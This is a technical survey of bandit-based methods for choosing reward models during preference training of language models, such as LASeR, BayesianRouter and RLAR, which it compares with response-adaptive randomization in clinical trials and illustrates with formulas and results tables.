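# Adaptive selection of reward models under drift, and the lessons of response-adaptive clinical trials

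## Background: reward models, bandits and adaptive trials

A language model in training is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it produces text with certain probabilities, which training changes. A *reward model* is a second model that scores or ranks the policy's outputs to provide the training signal. Reward models often disagree, and developers rarely know in advance which one suits a given task. Some researchers therefore use adaptive selection, in which an algorithm called a *selector* chooses from a pool of reward models throughout training, favouring those that have worked well so far.

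Some clinical trials use a closely related method called *response-adaptive randomization* (RAR). The trial assigns each new patient to a treatment at random, but the odds change with earlier patients' outcomes, usually in favour of the treatment that seems to be working best. In both settings, later choices depend on comparisons made under earlier conditions, and conditions change. Biostatisticians have worked on the resulting errors for decades.

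### From judgements to training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer. They then fit a reward model $r$ to those choices, commonly through the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ to the difference between their scores:

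$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. If one reward model gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, that is therefore no evidence that the models disagree.

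Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model is reliable over a certain range of text, and training can move the policy outside that range.

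Fitting a good reward model is hard, and a poor one can spoil the policy, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without one. For any reward function, the policy that best solves the penalized problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation recovers the reward from the policy. It equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Preference labels can therefore train the policy directly. Write $s(y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for answer $y$ and the reference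 model's. With $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for one pair, which training averages over the whole set, is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The bracket compares how far the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability above the reference model's with how far it has raised the rejected answer's. The loss falls as the margin between the two widens. At first the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69; when the whole bracketed difference reaches 2, the loss is about 0.13. Only the margin counts, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls more. Each update gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly. The formula still penalizes straying from the reference model because it includes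 that model's probabilities, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. No term measures whether the labels are right, so a low loss shows only that the policy agrees with them, whoever or whatever supplied them.

The original version of DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs with human labels. Later methods reintroduce a reward model to label the pairs. The policy generates several answers, the reward model's scores determine which are preferred and which rejected, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle repeats. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop, with a selector choosing the reward model for each batch. Its reference model is the policy from the previous iteration, so the reference in the loss also changes with each iteration.

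### Bandits, exploration and regret

A selector that chooses from a pool of *evaluators* (reward models, language models prompted to judge, and people) has a *multi-armed bandit* problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a player who repeatedly picks one of $K$ options, called *arms*, and sees only that arm's payoff. Here the arms are the evaluators, and the payoff is the *selector's score*, the number that the selector receives after using an evaluator. This score is separate from the reward that the evaluator gives to the policy's outputs.

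The difficulty is to balance *exploiting* the arm that looks best against *exploring* arms about which little is known. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. Two have been tried a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has been tried five times, with two successes. A greedy player, who always chooses the arm with the highest estimate, will almost always stay with the first arm. But five tries are too few to judge the third arm, which may well be the best. A greedy player can also settle on a worse arm because of early luck. If an arm with a true success rate of 0.7 happens to succeed on its first two tries, the player keeps choosing it and never learns that another arm has a success rate of 0.9.

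*Regret* measures what such mistakes cost. After $n$ rounds it is the total that the best single arm would have paid, minus the total that the player received:

$$R_n = \max_{i} G_i - G$$

where $G_i$ is the total that arm $i$ alone would have paid over the $n$ rounds and $G$ is the total that the player actually collected. If each arm's average payoff stays fixed, expected regret against the arm with the highest average comes down to simple bookkeeping: an arm whose average falls 0.2 short of the best costs 10 units if the player picks it 50 times. For success-or-failure payoffs of this fixed kind, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that a strategy which does consistently well across problems must still let its regret grow at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some exploration is unavoidable, though it can become rare.

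*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average and choose the arm with the highest sum. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard bonus is $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / (2T_i)}$, where $t$ is the round, $T_i$ is the number of times the player has chosen arm $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the rule explores. With $\alpha = 3$, the three arms in the example above would score about 0.71, 0.51 and 1.91, so the rule would next choose the third arm, which has barely been tried. If that arm kept succeeding 40% of the time, the rule would return to the first arm once the third had been tried about 120 times in total. The choice is deterministic given the record of results, except perhaps when arms tie.

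*Thompson sampling* chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. When each result is a success or a failure, the player keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown success rate, draws one rate from each distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. In the same example, Russo and colleagues put the choice probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the second arm, which is well known and clearly worse, gets essentially no further tries. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, first proved that the rule's expected regret grows only logarithmically when the arms' success rates stay fixed.

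Exp3, a version of *exponential weights*, drops the assumption of fixed averages and lets an adversary set the payoffs. The adversary could make every choice of a predictable player a bad one, so Exp3 draws its arm at random. It divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that arm, and records zero for the others. If an arm has a one-in-ten chance of selection and a loss of 0.5, Exp3 records a loss of 5, but only one time in ten, so the estimate is right on average. The next round's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(-\eta \tilde{L}_i)$, where $\tilde{L}_i$ is the running total of these estimated losses and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that a well-tuned Exp3 keeps expected regret below $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$ against any sequence of payoffs fixed in advance. For four arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 333, or 0.03 per round. However,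 estimates for rarely chosen arms vary widely. Regret is also still measured against the best *single* arm over the whole run, which may be a poor standard if the best arm changes halfway.

### Randomized and response-adaptive trials

A bandit player tries to maximize reward, whereas clinical trials have traditionally aimed to find out which treatment works and to convince people outside the trial. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) traces the random assignment of treatments to the statistician R. A. Fisher and, in medicine, to A. Bradford Hill's 1946 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. An investigator who can foresee the next assignment may enrol a patient who seems to suit it, which can leave one group sicker than the other. Random assignment largely prevents this if the trial also conceals upcoming assignments. It also tends to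 balance the groups on every characteristic, including unmeasured ones. Finally, it provides a basis for statistical tests, because an analyst who knows how the patients were randomized can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

RAR assigns treatments at random but changes the probabilities as results come in. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally through the *allocation probability*, the chance that the next patient receives a given treatment, which depends on all earlier assignments and outcomes. With two treatments, equal randomization keeps this probability at one half throughout, while Thompson's rule sets it to the current probability that the treatment is the better one. The definition requires every allocation probability to stay above zero. This excludes deterministic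 rules such as a UCB selector, which adapts to results but does not randomize.

The benefit to patients can be calculated in a simple case. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) considers two treatments with unknown success rates, where every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Any scheme that ignores the accumulating results has an expected success rate of one half. The best adaptive scheme raises this to 5/9 with four patients and about 65% with a hundred. The upper limit for any number of patients is two thirds. The four-patient case also illustrates exploration. If the first treatment succeeds once and then fails once, both treatments have an expected success rate of one half, but the third patient should receive the untried one because its result is more useful for deciding how to treat the fourth.

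Three measures describe how reliable a trial's conclusions are. The *type I error rate* is how often a test finds a difference between treatments that do not differ; confirmatory trials usually limit it to 5% or 2.5%. Berry stresses that it is a property of the design before any data come in, not of a particular result. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and it depends heavily on the number of patients. Robertson and colleagues calculate that an equally randomized trial needs about 654 patients to distinguish a 35% success rate from a 25% one with 80% power. *Bias* is the systematic tendency of an estimate to miss the true value in one direction. Robertson and colleagues name two sources of bias in adaptive trials: the adaptation itself, and changes in the underlying distribution of the data during the trial, as when outcomes improve over time for every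 patient.

Each measure has a counterpart in reward-model selection. A selector's record may make one of two equally good evaluators look better, it may be too short to reveal a real difference, or it may consistently overstate one evaluator's quality. More data will help with the second problem but will not necessarily correct the third.

### One rule, two histories

Bandit research and adaptive trials share an origin. W. R. Thompson proposed his rule in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments, and the mathematician Herbert Robbins formulated the general problem in its classic form in 1952. The two vocabularies still translate almost word for word. As *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* notes, an *algorithm* and its *arms* in bandit research correspond to a *design* and its *treatments* in a trial. Researchers largely ignored Thompson's rule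 for most of the twentieth century. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), interest revived after experiments published in 2010 and 2011 showed the rule outperforming the leading alternatives. Companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix went on to use it.

Trialists were slower to adopt response-adaptive randomisation (RAR). Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, searched for trials that planned to use RAR and found 65 up to October 2023. The first dates from 1985, and the next followed eighteen years later. Berry, who had promoted bandit designs since the 1970s, writes of his early efforts to persuade trialists: "On that score I failed miserably." Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, name loss of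 statistical power as a major reason for the reluctance. In an editorial of September 2026, Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues add two other standing objections, bias from time trends and the difficulty of drawing valid conclusions afterwards, though they see the debate moving from whether to use RAR towards how and when. Trialists' greater caution is unsurprising, because a wrong trial result may settle how doctors treat a disease, whereas a website that shows a slightly worse advertisement for a week loses a little money.

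Those questions now apply to training language models. The logarithmic guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling assume that each arm's payoffs keep the same distribution. Exp3 allows payoffs to change over time, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that regret becomes ambiguous once payoffs depend on the player's earlier choices. The formula credits the best single arm with the payoffs that arose while the player was switching between arms, and those payoffs might have been different if the player had used that arm throughout. A selector of reward models faces this problem because each reward model it picks helps shape the policy that the next one will judge. This raises the question of whether comparisons between reward models can be trusted when both the assignment rule and the policy being judged change over time.

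## How bandits choose reward models during training

Researchers used bandits to guide the training of neural networks before anyone applied them to pools of reward models. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) treats training tasks as arms and uses a bandit to choose which task the network trains on next. How much the network can still learn from a task changes during training, so the method uses Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3 for problems in which the best arm changes. Exp3.S gives every task a small minimum probability, so it continues to try even tasks with a poor record.

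In *DORB*, Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020) used a bandit to choose between rewards instead of tasks. They trained text generators on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. A generator trained on one metric tends to improve on that metric and little else, so they used an Exp3 bandit to switch between several. After each stretch of training, they measured the generator on held-out data with every metric and used the average as the bandit's feedback. They also tried Exp3.S, UCB and a contextual bandit, but kept plain Exp3 for its performance and stability.

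*ORSO* (2024) trains a separate policy for each candidate reward function, so no candidate inherits a policy that another has shaped. The selector chooses which policy to train next and scores it by its performance on the actual task. LASeR lacks both safeguards because all its reward models train the same policy and its selector learns from the training loss, not from an outside measure of performance.

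### One training step in LASeR

Nguyen and colleagues presented LASeR at NeurIPS in 2025. Its pool of reward models consists of four chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Zephyr-7B-Alpha, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Eurus-7B-KTO and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Each model's score for a response is the log probability it assigns to that response given the prompt. The policy in the main experiments is Llama-3-8B.

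Each training batch contains 16 prompts. The selector picks one reward model for the whole batch because loading a different one for every prompt would be slow. The policy generates 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen model scores them, and the policy trains on ten random pairs of responses per prompt. Chat prompts use the DPO loss. Reasoning tasks add a second term that falls as the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability. The selector then receives its own score for the batch and updates its record of that reward model.

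The selection rule, LinUCB, is a *contextual* bandit, meaning that it predicts each arm's score from a description of the case at hand. This description, the context, is a vector $c$ of 4,096 numbers. To obtain it, LASeR runs each prompt through the policy, takes the policy's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word), and averages over the batch. For each reward model $k$ the selector stores a matrix $A_k$, which summarizes the contexts in which it has used that model, and a vector $b_k$, which combines those contexts with the scores that followed. It then picks the model

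$$j = \arg\max_{k}\Big(c^\top \hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}\Big), \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

The first term is the predicted score in this context. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large when the selector has rarely used model $k$ in similar contexts, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. After the batch, the selector updates only the chosen model $j$, using the score $r$:

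$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + c\,c^\top, \qquad b_j \leftarrow b_j + r\,c$$

Each matrix starts as the identity and each vector with random entries.

Suppose the context is a single number that always equals 1, and $b$ starts at zero. Then $A$ is one plus the number of uses, the prediction is close to the average score, and the bonus is $\alpha$ divided by the square root of $A$. With $\alpha = 1$, a model that has averaged 0.6 over 99 uses gets $0.594 + 0.1$, or about 0.69. A second model that has averaged 0.5 over three uses gets $0.375 + 0.5$, or about 0.88, so the selector picks it. If the second model keeps averaging 0.5, the selector returns to the first once the second has had about 21 uses in total.

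This bonus doesn't grow while a model goes unused, unlike the UCB bonus, which has a factor of $\ln t$. The bandit returns to a model with a poor early record only if the leading model's estimate drops or a batch arrives with an unfamiliar context.

The context also comes from the network being trained. The same prompt may produce one vector in the first iteration and a different one in the eighth, yet $A$ and $b$ add the two together as if they were measurements on the same scale. Both sums give the earliest batches as much weight as the latest. The selector does take little compute, however. Nguyen and colleagues report that its matrix calculations add 1.27 seconds, compared with 36.39 seconds for a forward and backward pass of the policy.

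### The score from which LASeR learns

The selector's score starts from the negative of the training loss on the batch, so a lower loss means a higher score. One passage in the paper describes it as the amount by which the loss fell, but the update formula uses the loss itself. Losses have no natural range, so LASeR rescales them against their own history, following the 2017 curriculum work. Write $u_t$ for the negative loss on batch $t$, and $q^{20}_t$ and $q^{80}_t$ for the 20th and 80th percentiles of all the earlier values. The score is

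$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u_t < q^{20}_t \\ 1 & \text{if } u_t > q^{80}_t \\ \dfrac{u_t - q^{20}_t}{q^{80}_t - q^{20}_t} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the two percentiles are −0.70 and −0.50, a batch with a loss of 0.60 scores 0.5, and any batch with a loss below 0.50 scores 1. Pasunuru and colleagues used the same rule and percentiles, but over a window of recent values. LASeR's history goes back to the start of training and pools all four reward models, so a steady fall in the loss would raise the score of whichever model was in use.

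Nguyen and colleagues take a low loss as a sign that the reward model's rankings were clear and consistent enough to learn from. They add that a policy with some fine-tuning can usually tell good answers from bad. They checked this on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark made up of answer pairs with known preferences. Llama-3-8B gave the preferred answer a higher probability in most pairs, though the differences clustered near zero.

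They also tried a score based on correctness instead of the loss. For questions with known answers, the score was the correctness of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It did worse, with an average accuracy of 73.87%, below the 74.74% for random selection. They don't explain this surprising result. The selector may have had little to learn from, because the difference is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong.

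### LASeR's results on reasoning and chat

The main comparison uses three sets of questions with known answers: StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the preference labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
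|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on human answers only) | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
| Zephyr alone, top of the four on RewardBench | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Qwen alone, best of the four in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Random model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Models in a fixed order | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Average of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
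| Pairs on which the four agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR's selector, trained elsewhere and frozen | 85.78 | 74.58 | 68.37 | 76.24 |

LASeR has the highest average, but the size of its gain depends on the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues claim a gain of 1.45 points over the "best RM", which is the model a user would have picked from the leaderboard. The gain over Qwen, the best single model in hindsight, is 1.19 points. Random selection achieves 2.91 of LASeR's 4.49-point gain over the starting policy, so roughly two-thirds of the benefit comes from training on preferences at all, and about a third from choosing the reward model well. The random and fixed-order runs also took longer to converge and ran for 25 iterations, compared with 10 for the others, so LASeR's advantage over them includes a saving in time.

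The figures in the table come from single runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the methods with five random seeds each. LASeR averaged 85.87, 74.95 and 68.32 on the three sets, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.27. Zephyr used alone averaged more than a point lower on each. Agreement ranking came within 0.25 points of LASeR on MMLU, a gap smaller than the spread between runs of either method. Repeating seeds measures how much the training varies, but not how much the scores depend on the choice of test questions, which are the same in every run. StrategyQA's test set has only 556 questions, so LASeR's lead of 1.6 points over Zephyr there amounts to about nine questions.

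Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Nguyen and colleagues compared policies in pairs. They trained the policies on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o choose between two policies' responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a correction for length. LASeR's policy won 56.34% of comparisons with the policy trained using Zephyr alone, 72.69% with the one trained on averaged scores, and 78.33% with the one trained on randomly chosen reward models. The policy trained using OLMo, the weakest of the four reward models on this test, did better against LASeR's than the random-choice policy did, losing 66.72% of comparisons. Random mixing therefore seems to have been worse than using any single model, whereas on the reasoning sets it beat the average single model by about a point. Matching models to prompts apparently matters more when the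 prompts vary widely.

LASeR's choices on WildChat also look sensible. Qwen labelled about half of the mathematics prompts, while for creative writing the selector used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. The models' RewardBench scores follow a similar pattern, with Qwen far behind on chat and well ahead on reasoning. When the WildChat selector chose a model for each pair in RewardBench, the chosen models agreed with the known preferences more often than any single model did. This is the most direct evidence that a selector can learn something about accuracy from training loss.

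Context, by contrast, helped little on the reasoning sets. Exp3, which does not use the prompts, averaged 76.4. NeuralUCB, which replaces LinUCB's linear prediction with a small neural network, reached 76.8 but took 10.27 hours on average instead of 5.92. Averaging 16 shuffled questions from the same dataset probably makes the batches look similar.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the selector with unreliable reward models. They added random noise to the models' scores while training on GSM8K. At a noise level of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy, the Exp3 version 0.26, and the fixed order 1.6. In a second test, they had the selector choose among automatic measures of reasoning quality, including several that correlate poorly with human judgement. LASeR lost 0.13 points and the fixed order 2.15. The random noise in the first test makes rankings less consistent without favouring any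 particular sort of answer, and the training loss is good at detecting inconsistency. Neither test covers the harder case of a reward model that consistently scores, say, longer answers higher.

### A selector frozen before training begins

The last row of the table gives the most direct evidence on whether adaptation is worth its difficulties. Nguyen and colleagues took a selector trained on WildChat, stopped updating it, and used it to train a fresh copy of the starting policy on the reasoning sets. The average was 76.24, versus 76.32 with the selector that kept learning, a negligible difference compared with the variation between seeds.

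On these tasks, adapting *during* the run added nothing measurable. The selector helped by matching reward models to prompts, which it could learn beforehand from other data. Perhaps the four models' relative usefulness hardly changed as the policy trained. Or perhaps it did change and the adaptive selector failed to track it, which would be unsurprising because LinUCB weights old and new batches equally. The GSM8K scores support the first explanation, because they settled after six to eight iterations with Qwen and Zephyr still near the top. But the selector itself produced these scores, so they aren't conclusive.

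A frozen selector isn't necessarily a good one. A fixed classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on RewardBench's 2,985 examples averaged 74.60, slightly worse than random choice. The frozen bandit had the advantage of having learned with the same four reward models and the same kind of policy, on tens of thousands of prompts, a fifth of them mathematical. Someone with a new pool of reward models would have to do that first run themselves. The frozen bandit's result also comes from a single run, and even a frozen LinUCB rule isn't entirely fixed, because the policy that encodes each prompt for it keeps changing.

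LASeR's tests on long documents also separate the effect of selecting a reward model from the effect of adapting to drift, because the policy isn't trained during them. The policy writes several answers, the selector chooses a reward model, and that model picks one of the answers. On questions about a single document, this scored 37.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 34.83 for random selection and 35.12 for Zephyr alone. On summaries, Zephyr alone did slightly better. Choosing among reward models can evidently help even when there is no drift.

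### BayesianRouter: prior knowledge and a choice for each pair

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, build on LASeR but raise three objections to its design. First, one reward model labels a whole batch, although the prompts in it may suit different models. Second, the selector starts with no information about the models and uses poor ones while it learns. Third, in their experiments LinUCB "often collapses to a single fixed arm after a few batches", which they attribute to scarce observations and similar contexts. The formula makes this plausible, since a model's bonus never grows while the model goes unused. The varied choices on WildChat do not necessarily conflict with this finding, because Nguyen and colleagues sorted those batches by category, which made the contexts differ more than they would in shuffled data.

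BayesianRouter, their alternative, has an offline stage and an online one. In the offline stage, Wu and Lu run every reward model on 50,402 pairs of answers for which human preferences are known, and record which models pick the right answer. A small language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt with each answer and turns the pair into a vector $h$. The router learns a vector $E_n$ for each reward model $n$, and the product $h^\top E_n$ is that model's estimated ability on the pair. Wherever model $n$ was right and model $m$ was wrong, training lowers the loss

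$$-\log \sigma\big(h^\top E_n - h^\top E_m\big)$$

This again uses the Bradley-Terry model, but to compare reward models instead of answers. Pairs on which all the models agree don't help compare their ability, so a second part of the router learns from all pairs to predict separately whether each model will be right.

The online stage runs while the policy trains. It assumes that the selector's score for model $n$ on a pair is $w_n^\top h$ plus noise, and it represents what is known about $w_n$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. For every pair, the selector draws one $w_n$ per reward model and picks the model with the highest $w_n^\top h$. This is Thompson sampling with a context. After the batch, each model's distribution takes in the pairs that it labelled:

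$$\Sigma_n^{-1} \leftarrow \Sigma_n^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad \mu_n \leftarrow \Sigma_n\Big(\Sigma_{n,\text{old}}^{-1}\,\mu_{n,\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i r_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which Wu and Lu set to 1. The updates are nearly the same as LinUCB's, with $\Sigma_n^{-1}$ and $\mu_n$ in the roles of $A$ and $\hat\theta$, and old observations again never lose weight. To account for uncertainty, LinUCB adds a fixed bonus, while BayesianRouter draws at random, so every reward model keeps some chance of selection. BayesianRouter also takes its context from a separate small model, so training the policy doesn't change the context's coordinates.

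The online stage starts each $\mu_n$ at the offline estimate $E_n$. With a prior variance of 0.02 and a vector $h$ of length one, it takes about 50 similar pairs for the new evidence to weigh as much as the offline estimate. However, the two stages use different scales. The offline loss depends only on differences between models, so adding the same vector to every $E_n$ would leave it unchanged, whereas online scores lie between 0 and 1. As training goes on, estimates for frequently used models move towards the online scale, while those for neglected models stay where they were. The strong prior slows this shift but doesn't prevent it.

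The online score itself differs from LASeR's in one important step. The main text defines it as the negative DPO loss on the pair, but the full calculation, given in an appendix, first subtracts that loss from the average for the batch:

$$d_i = \bar{L}_t - L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and $\bar{L}_t$ is the mean over all pairs in batch $t$. LASeR's percentile rule then turns $d_i$ into a score between 0 and 1, using the history of these differences. If the loss falls by the same amount on every pair, the differences stay as they were. They also sum to zero in every batch. A reward model that labelled an entire batch would therefore have an average difference of exactly zero, however good or bad its labels.

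Subtracting the batch average doesn't make the pairs comparable, since some are harder than others and each is labelled by only one model. Wu and Lu tested a score that removes this problem but takes more computation. It runs every reward model on the same pair and gives the chosen model a 1 if its loss is no higher than the average across models, and a 0 otherwise. Because a pair allows only two possible labels, the chosen model scores 1 when it prefers the answer towards which the policy has already moved, or when all the models agree. In the conference version, *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2026) acknowledge that a loss-based score might favour such "easy" models. They argue that exploration soon moves the policy out of the narrow range in which a poor model can keep its loss low by agreeing with the policy, and that good reward models are more consistent over time.

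### BayesianRouter's results and ablations

Wu and Lu used four small reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and trained a policy from the Llama 3 family for one pass through the data. In the table below, the first three columns are win rates against the starting policy, judged by GPT-4, and the next two are accuracies. The last column comes from a separate replay test, which replaces fresh responses from the policy with 2,939 pairs whose preferences are known, so that the selected models' labels can be checked against them.

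| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | Correct labels in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 | 84.48 |
| Strongest single model in the replay (GRM-Llama3.2-3B) | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 | 87.65 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 | 85.64 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 | 85.54 |
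| Online stage only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 | 85.68 |
| Offline stage only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 | 88.23 |

BayesianRouter comes first in every column. LASeR beat every single reward model in the tests of Nguyen and colleagues, but here it falls below one fixed model in every column. Differences between the pools of reward models probably explain much of the reversal. In this pool, one model is strong almost everywhere, so a selector that starts without knowledge of the models gets worse results from each batch it uses on the others. BayesianRouter's online stage has the same problem when it runs alone, and beats that fixed model only on GSM8K, by 0.15 points.

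The offline stage alone does better than the online stage alone on every measure, which fits the success of LASeR's frozen selector. Here, however, adding online learning to the offline router improves results on all five benchmarks, by 1.62, 1.25, 1.80, 0.98 and 0.54 points. These gains are small. On MT-Bench, which has 80 prompts, the gain amounts to a single prompt, and on GSM8K it is about 13 questions out of 1,319. Wu and Lu do not report the spread across repeated runs for these comparisons, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would remain with a different seed.

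Wu and Lu argue for online learning because what the router learns offline transfers poorly to other data. On new pairs from one of its training datasets, the offline router chose a model with the right answer 90.31% of the time, against 81.43% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, a different benchmark, that margin of almost nine points shrank to 0.27. A policy in training also produces text unlike the offline data, so some correction seems desirable, but the method matters. Adding the offline and online estimates together with a fixed weight gave slightly worse results on all five benchmarks than the offline router alone, even at the best of the three weights Wu and Lu tried.

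The replay test measures how much the selector can learn from the online score. Online learning alone raised the share of correct labels from 84.48% under random choice to 85.68%, less than halfway to the 87.65% achieved by one fixed model. Adding it to the offline stage raised the share by 0.31 points, or about nine pairs. The run lasted only about 46 batches of 64 pairs, and the policy didn't generate the pairs, so the test can't show how well the selector follows a changing policy.

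Comparing all the reward models on the same pair raised the online stage's accuracy from 85.68% to 87.72%, and comparing a sample of three raised it to 87.38%. Most of the online stage's weakness therefore seems to come from comparing reward models on different pairs, which more exploration alone won't fix. However, the selector must then run several models on each pair, which gives up much of the computational saving that motivated selecting just one.

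### Selectors that don't learn from a running score

Other recent systems choose an evaluator for each case without a bandit. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a fast reward model for pairs where that model's uncertainty is low and sends the rest to a stronger, more expensive language model. At equal cost, this clearly outperformed choosing at random which pairs to send to the stronger model. The choice depends on uncertainty about the current pair, not on a comparison of the evaluators' past results.

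In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model agent to choose the reward model. The agent starts with one general reward model and, for each query, decides whether its existing tools are adequate. If they aren't, it searches a public repository for a suitable reward model or writes a program that checks the answer, such as by running submitted code against test cases. The collection of tools grows during training, but the agent chooses among them by matching the query to their descriptions rather than by tracking which ones lowered the policy's loss.

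To test the choices separately, Feng and colleagues gave the agent 400 items from RewardBench 2 and the 50 highest-ranked reward models of one common type. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the selected model passed 90.44% of the items. The best single model passed 87.19%, random selection 78.39%, and a perfect selector would have reached 93.47%. GPT-5.1's lead over the best single model was 13 items, but a weaker agent, GPT-4o, also beat that model, with 88.19%. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.51%. In training, replacing the agent's choices with random ones made the policy worse on almost every benchmark. The weak point is the model descriptions, which developers write. Feng and colleagues warn that some are out of date and that others could be written to attract selection.

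## What reliability means when the policy keeps changing

LASeR and BayesianRouter learn about their reward models from the policy's training loss, which can't show whether the labels are right. An evaluator's *reliability* is how often it agrees with a trusted judgement on a stated distribution of outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute it from pairs. They draw two answers to the same prompt from the policy $\pi$ and check whether the reward model $R$ ranks them in the same order as the trusted judge $R^*$:

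$$\text{Rel}(R;\pi) = \Pr_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\big[R \text{ and } R^* \text{ rank } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ in the same order}\big]$$

A coin toss would score 50%. Because the formula includes the policy, a reward model has no single reliability, and the figure can change during training even if the reward model's weights stay fixed. Reliability also depends on the prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a 2026 paper, treats a change in the prompts and a change in the policy's answers to them as separate sources of error.

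We also have to specify which judgement we trust. Ideally it comes from people, but most experiments use a larger "gold" model because it can label any number of fresh answers. Human judgement has weaknesses too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. The annotators failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many justified the choice they had not made.

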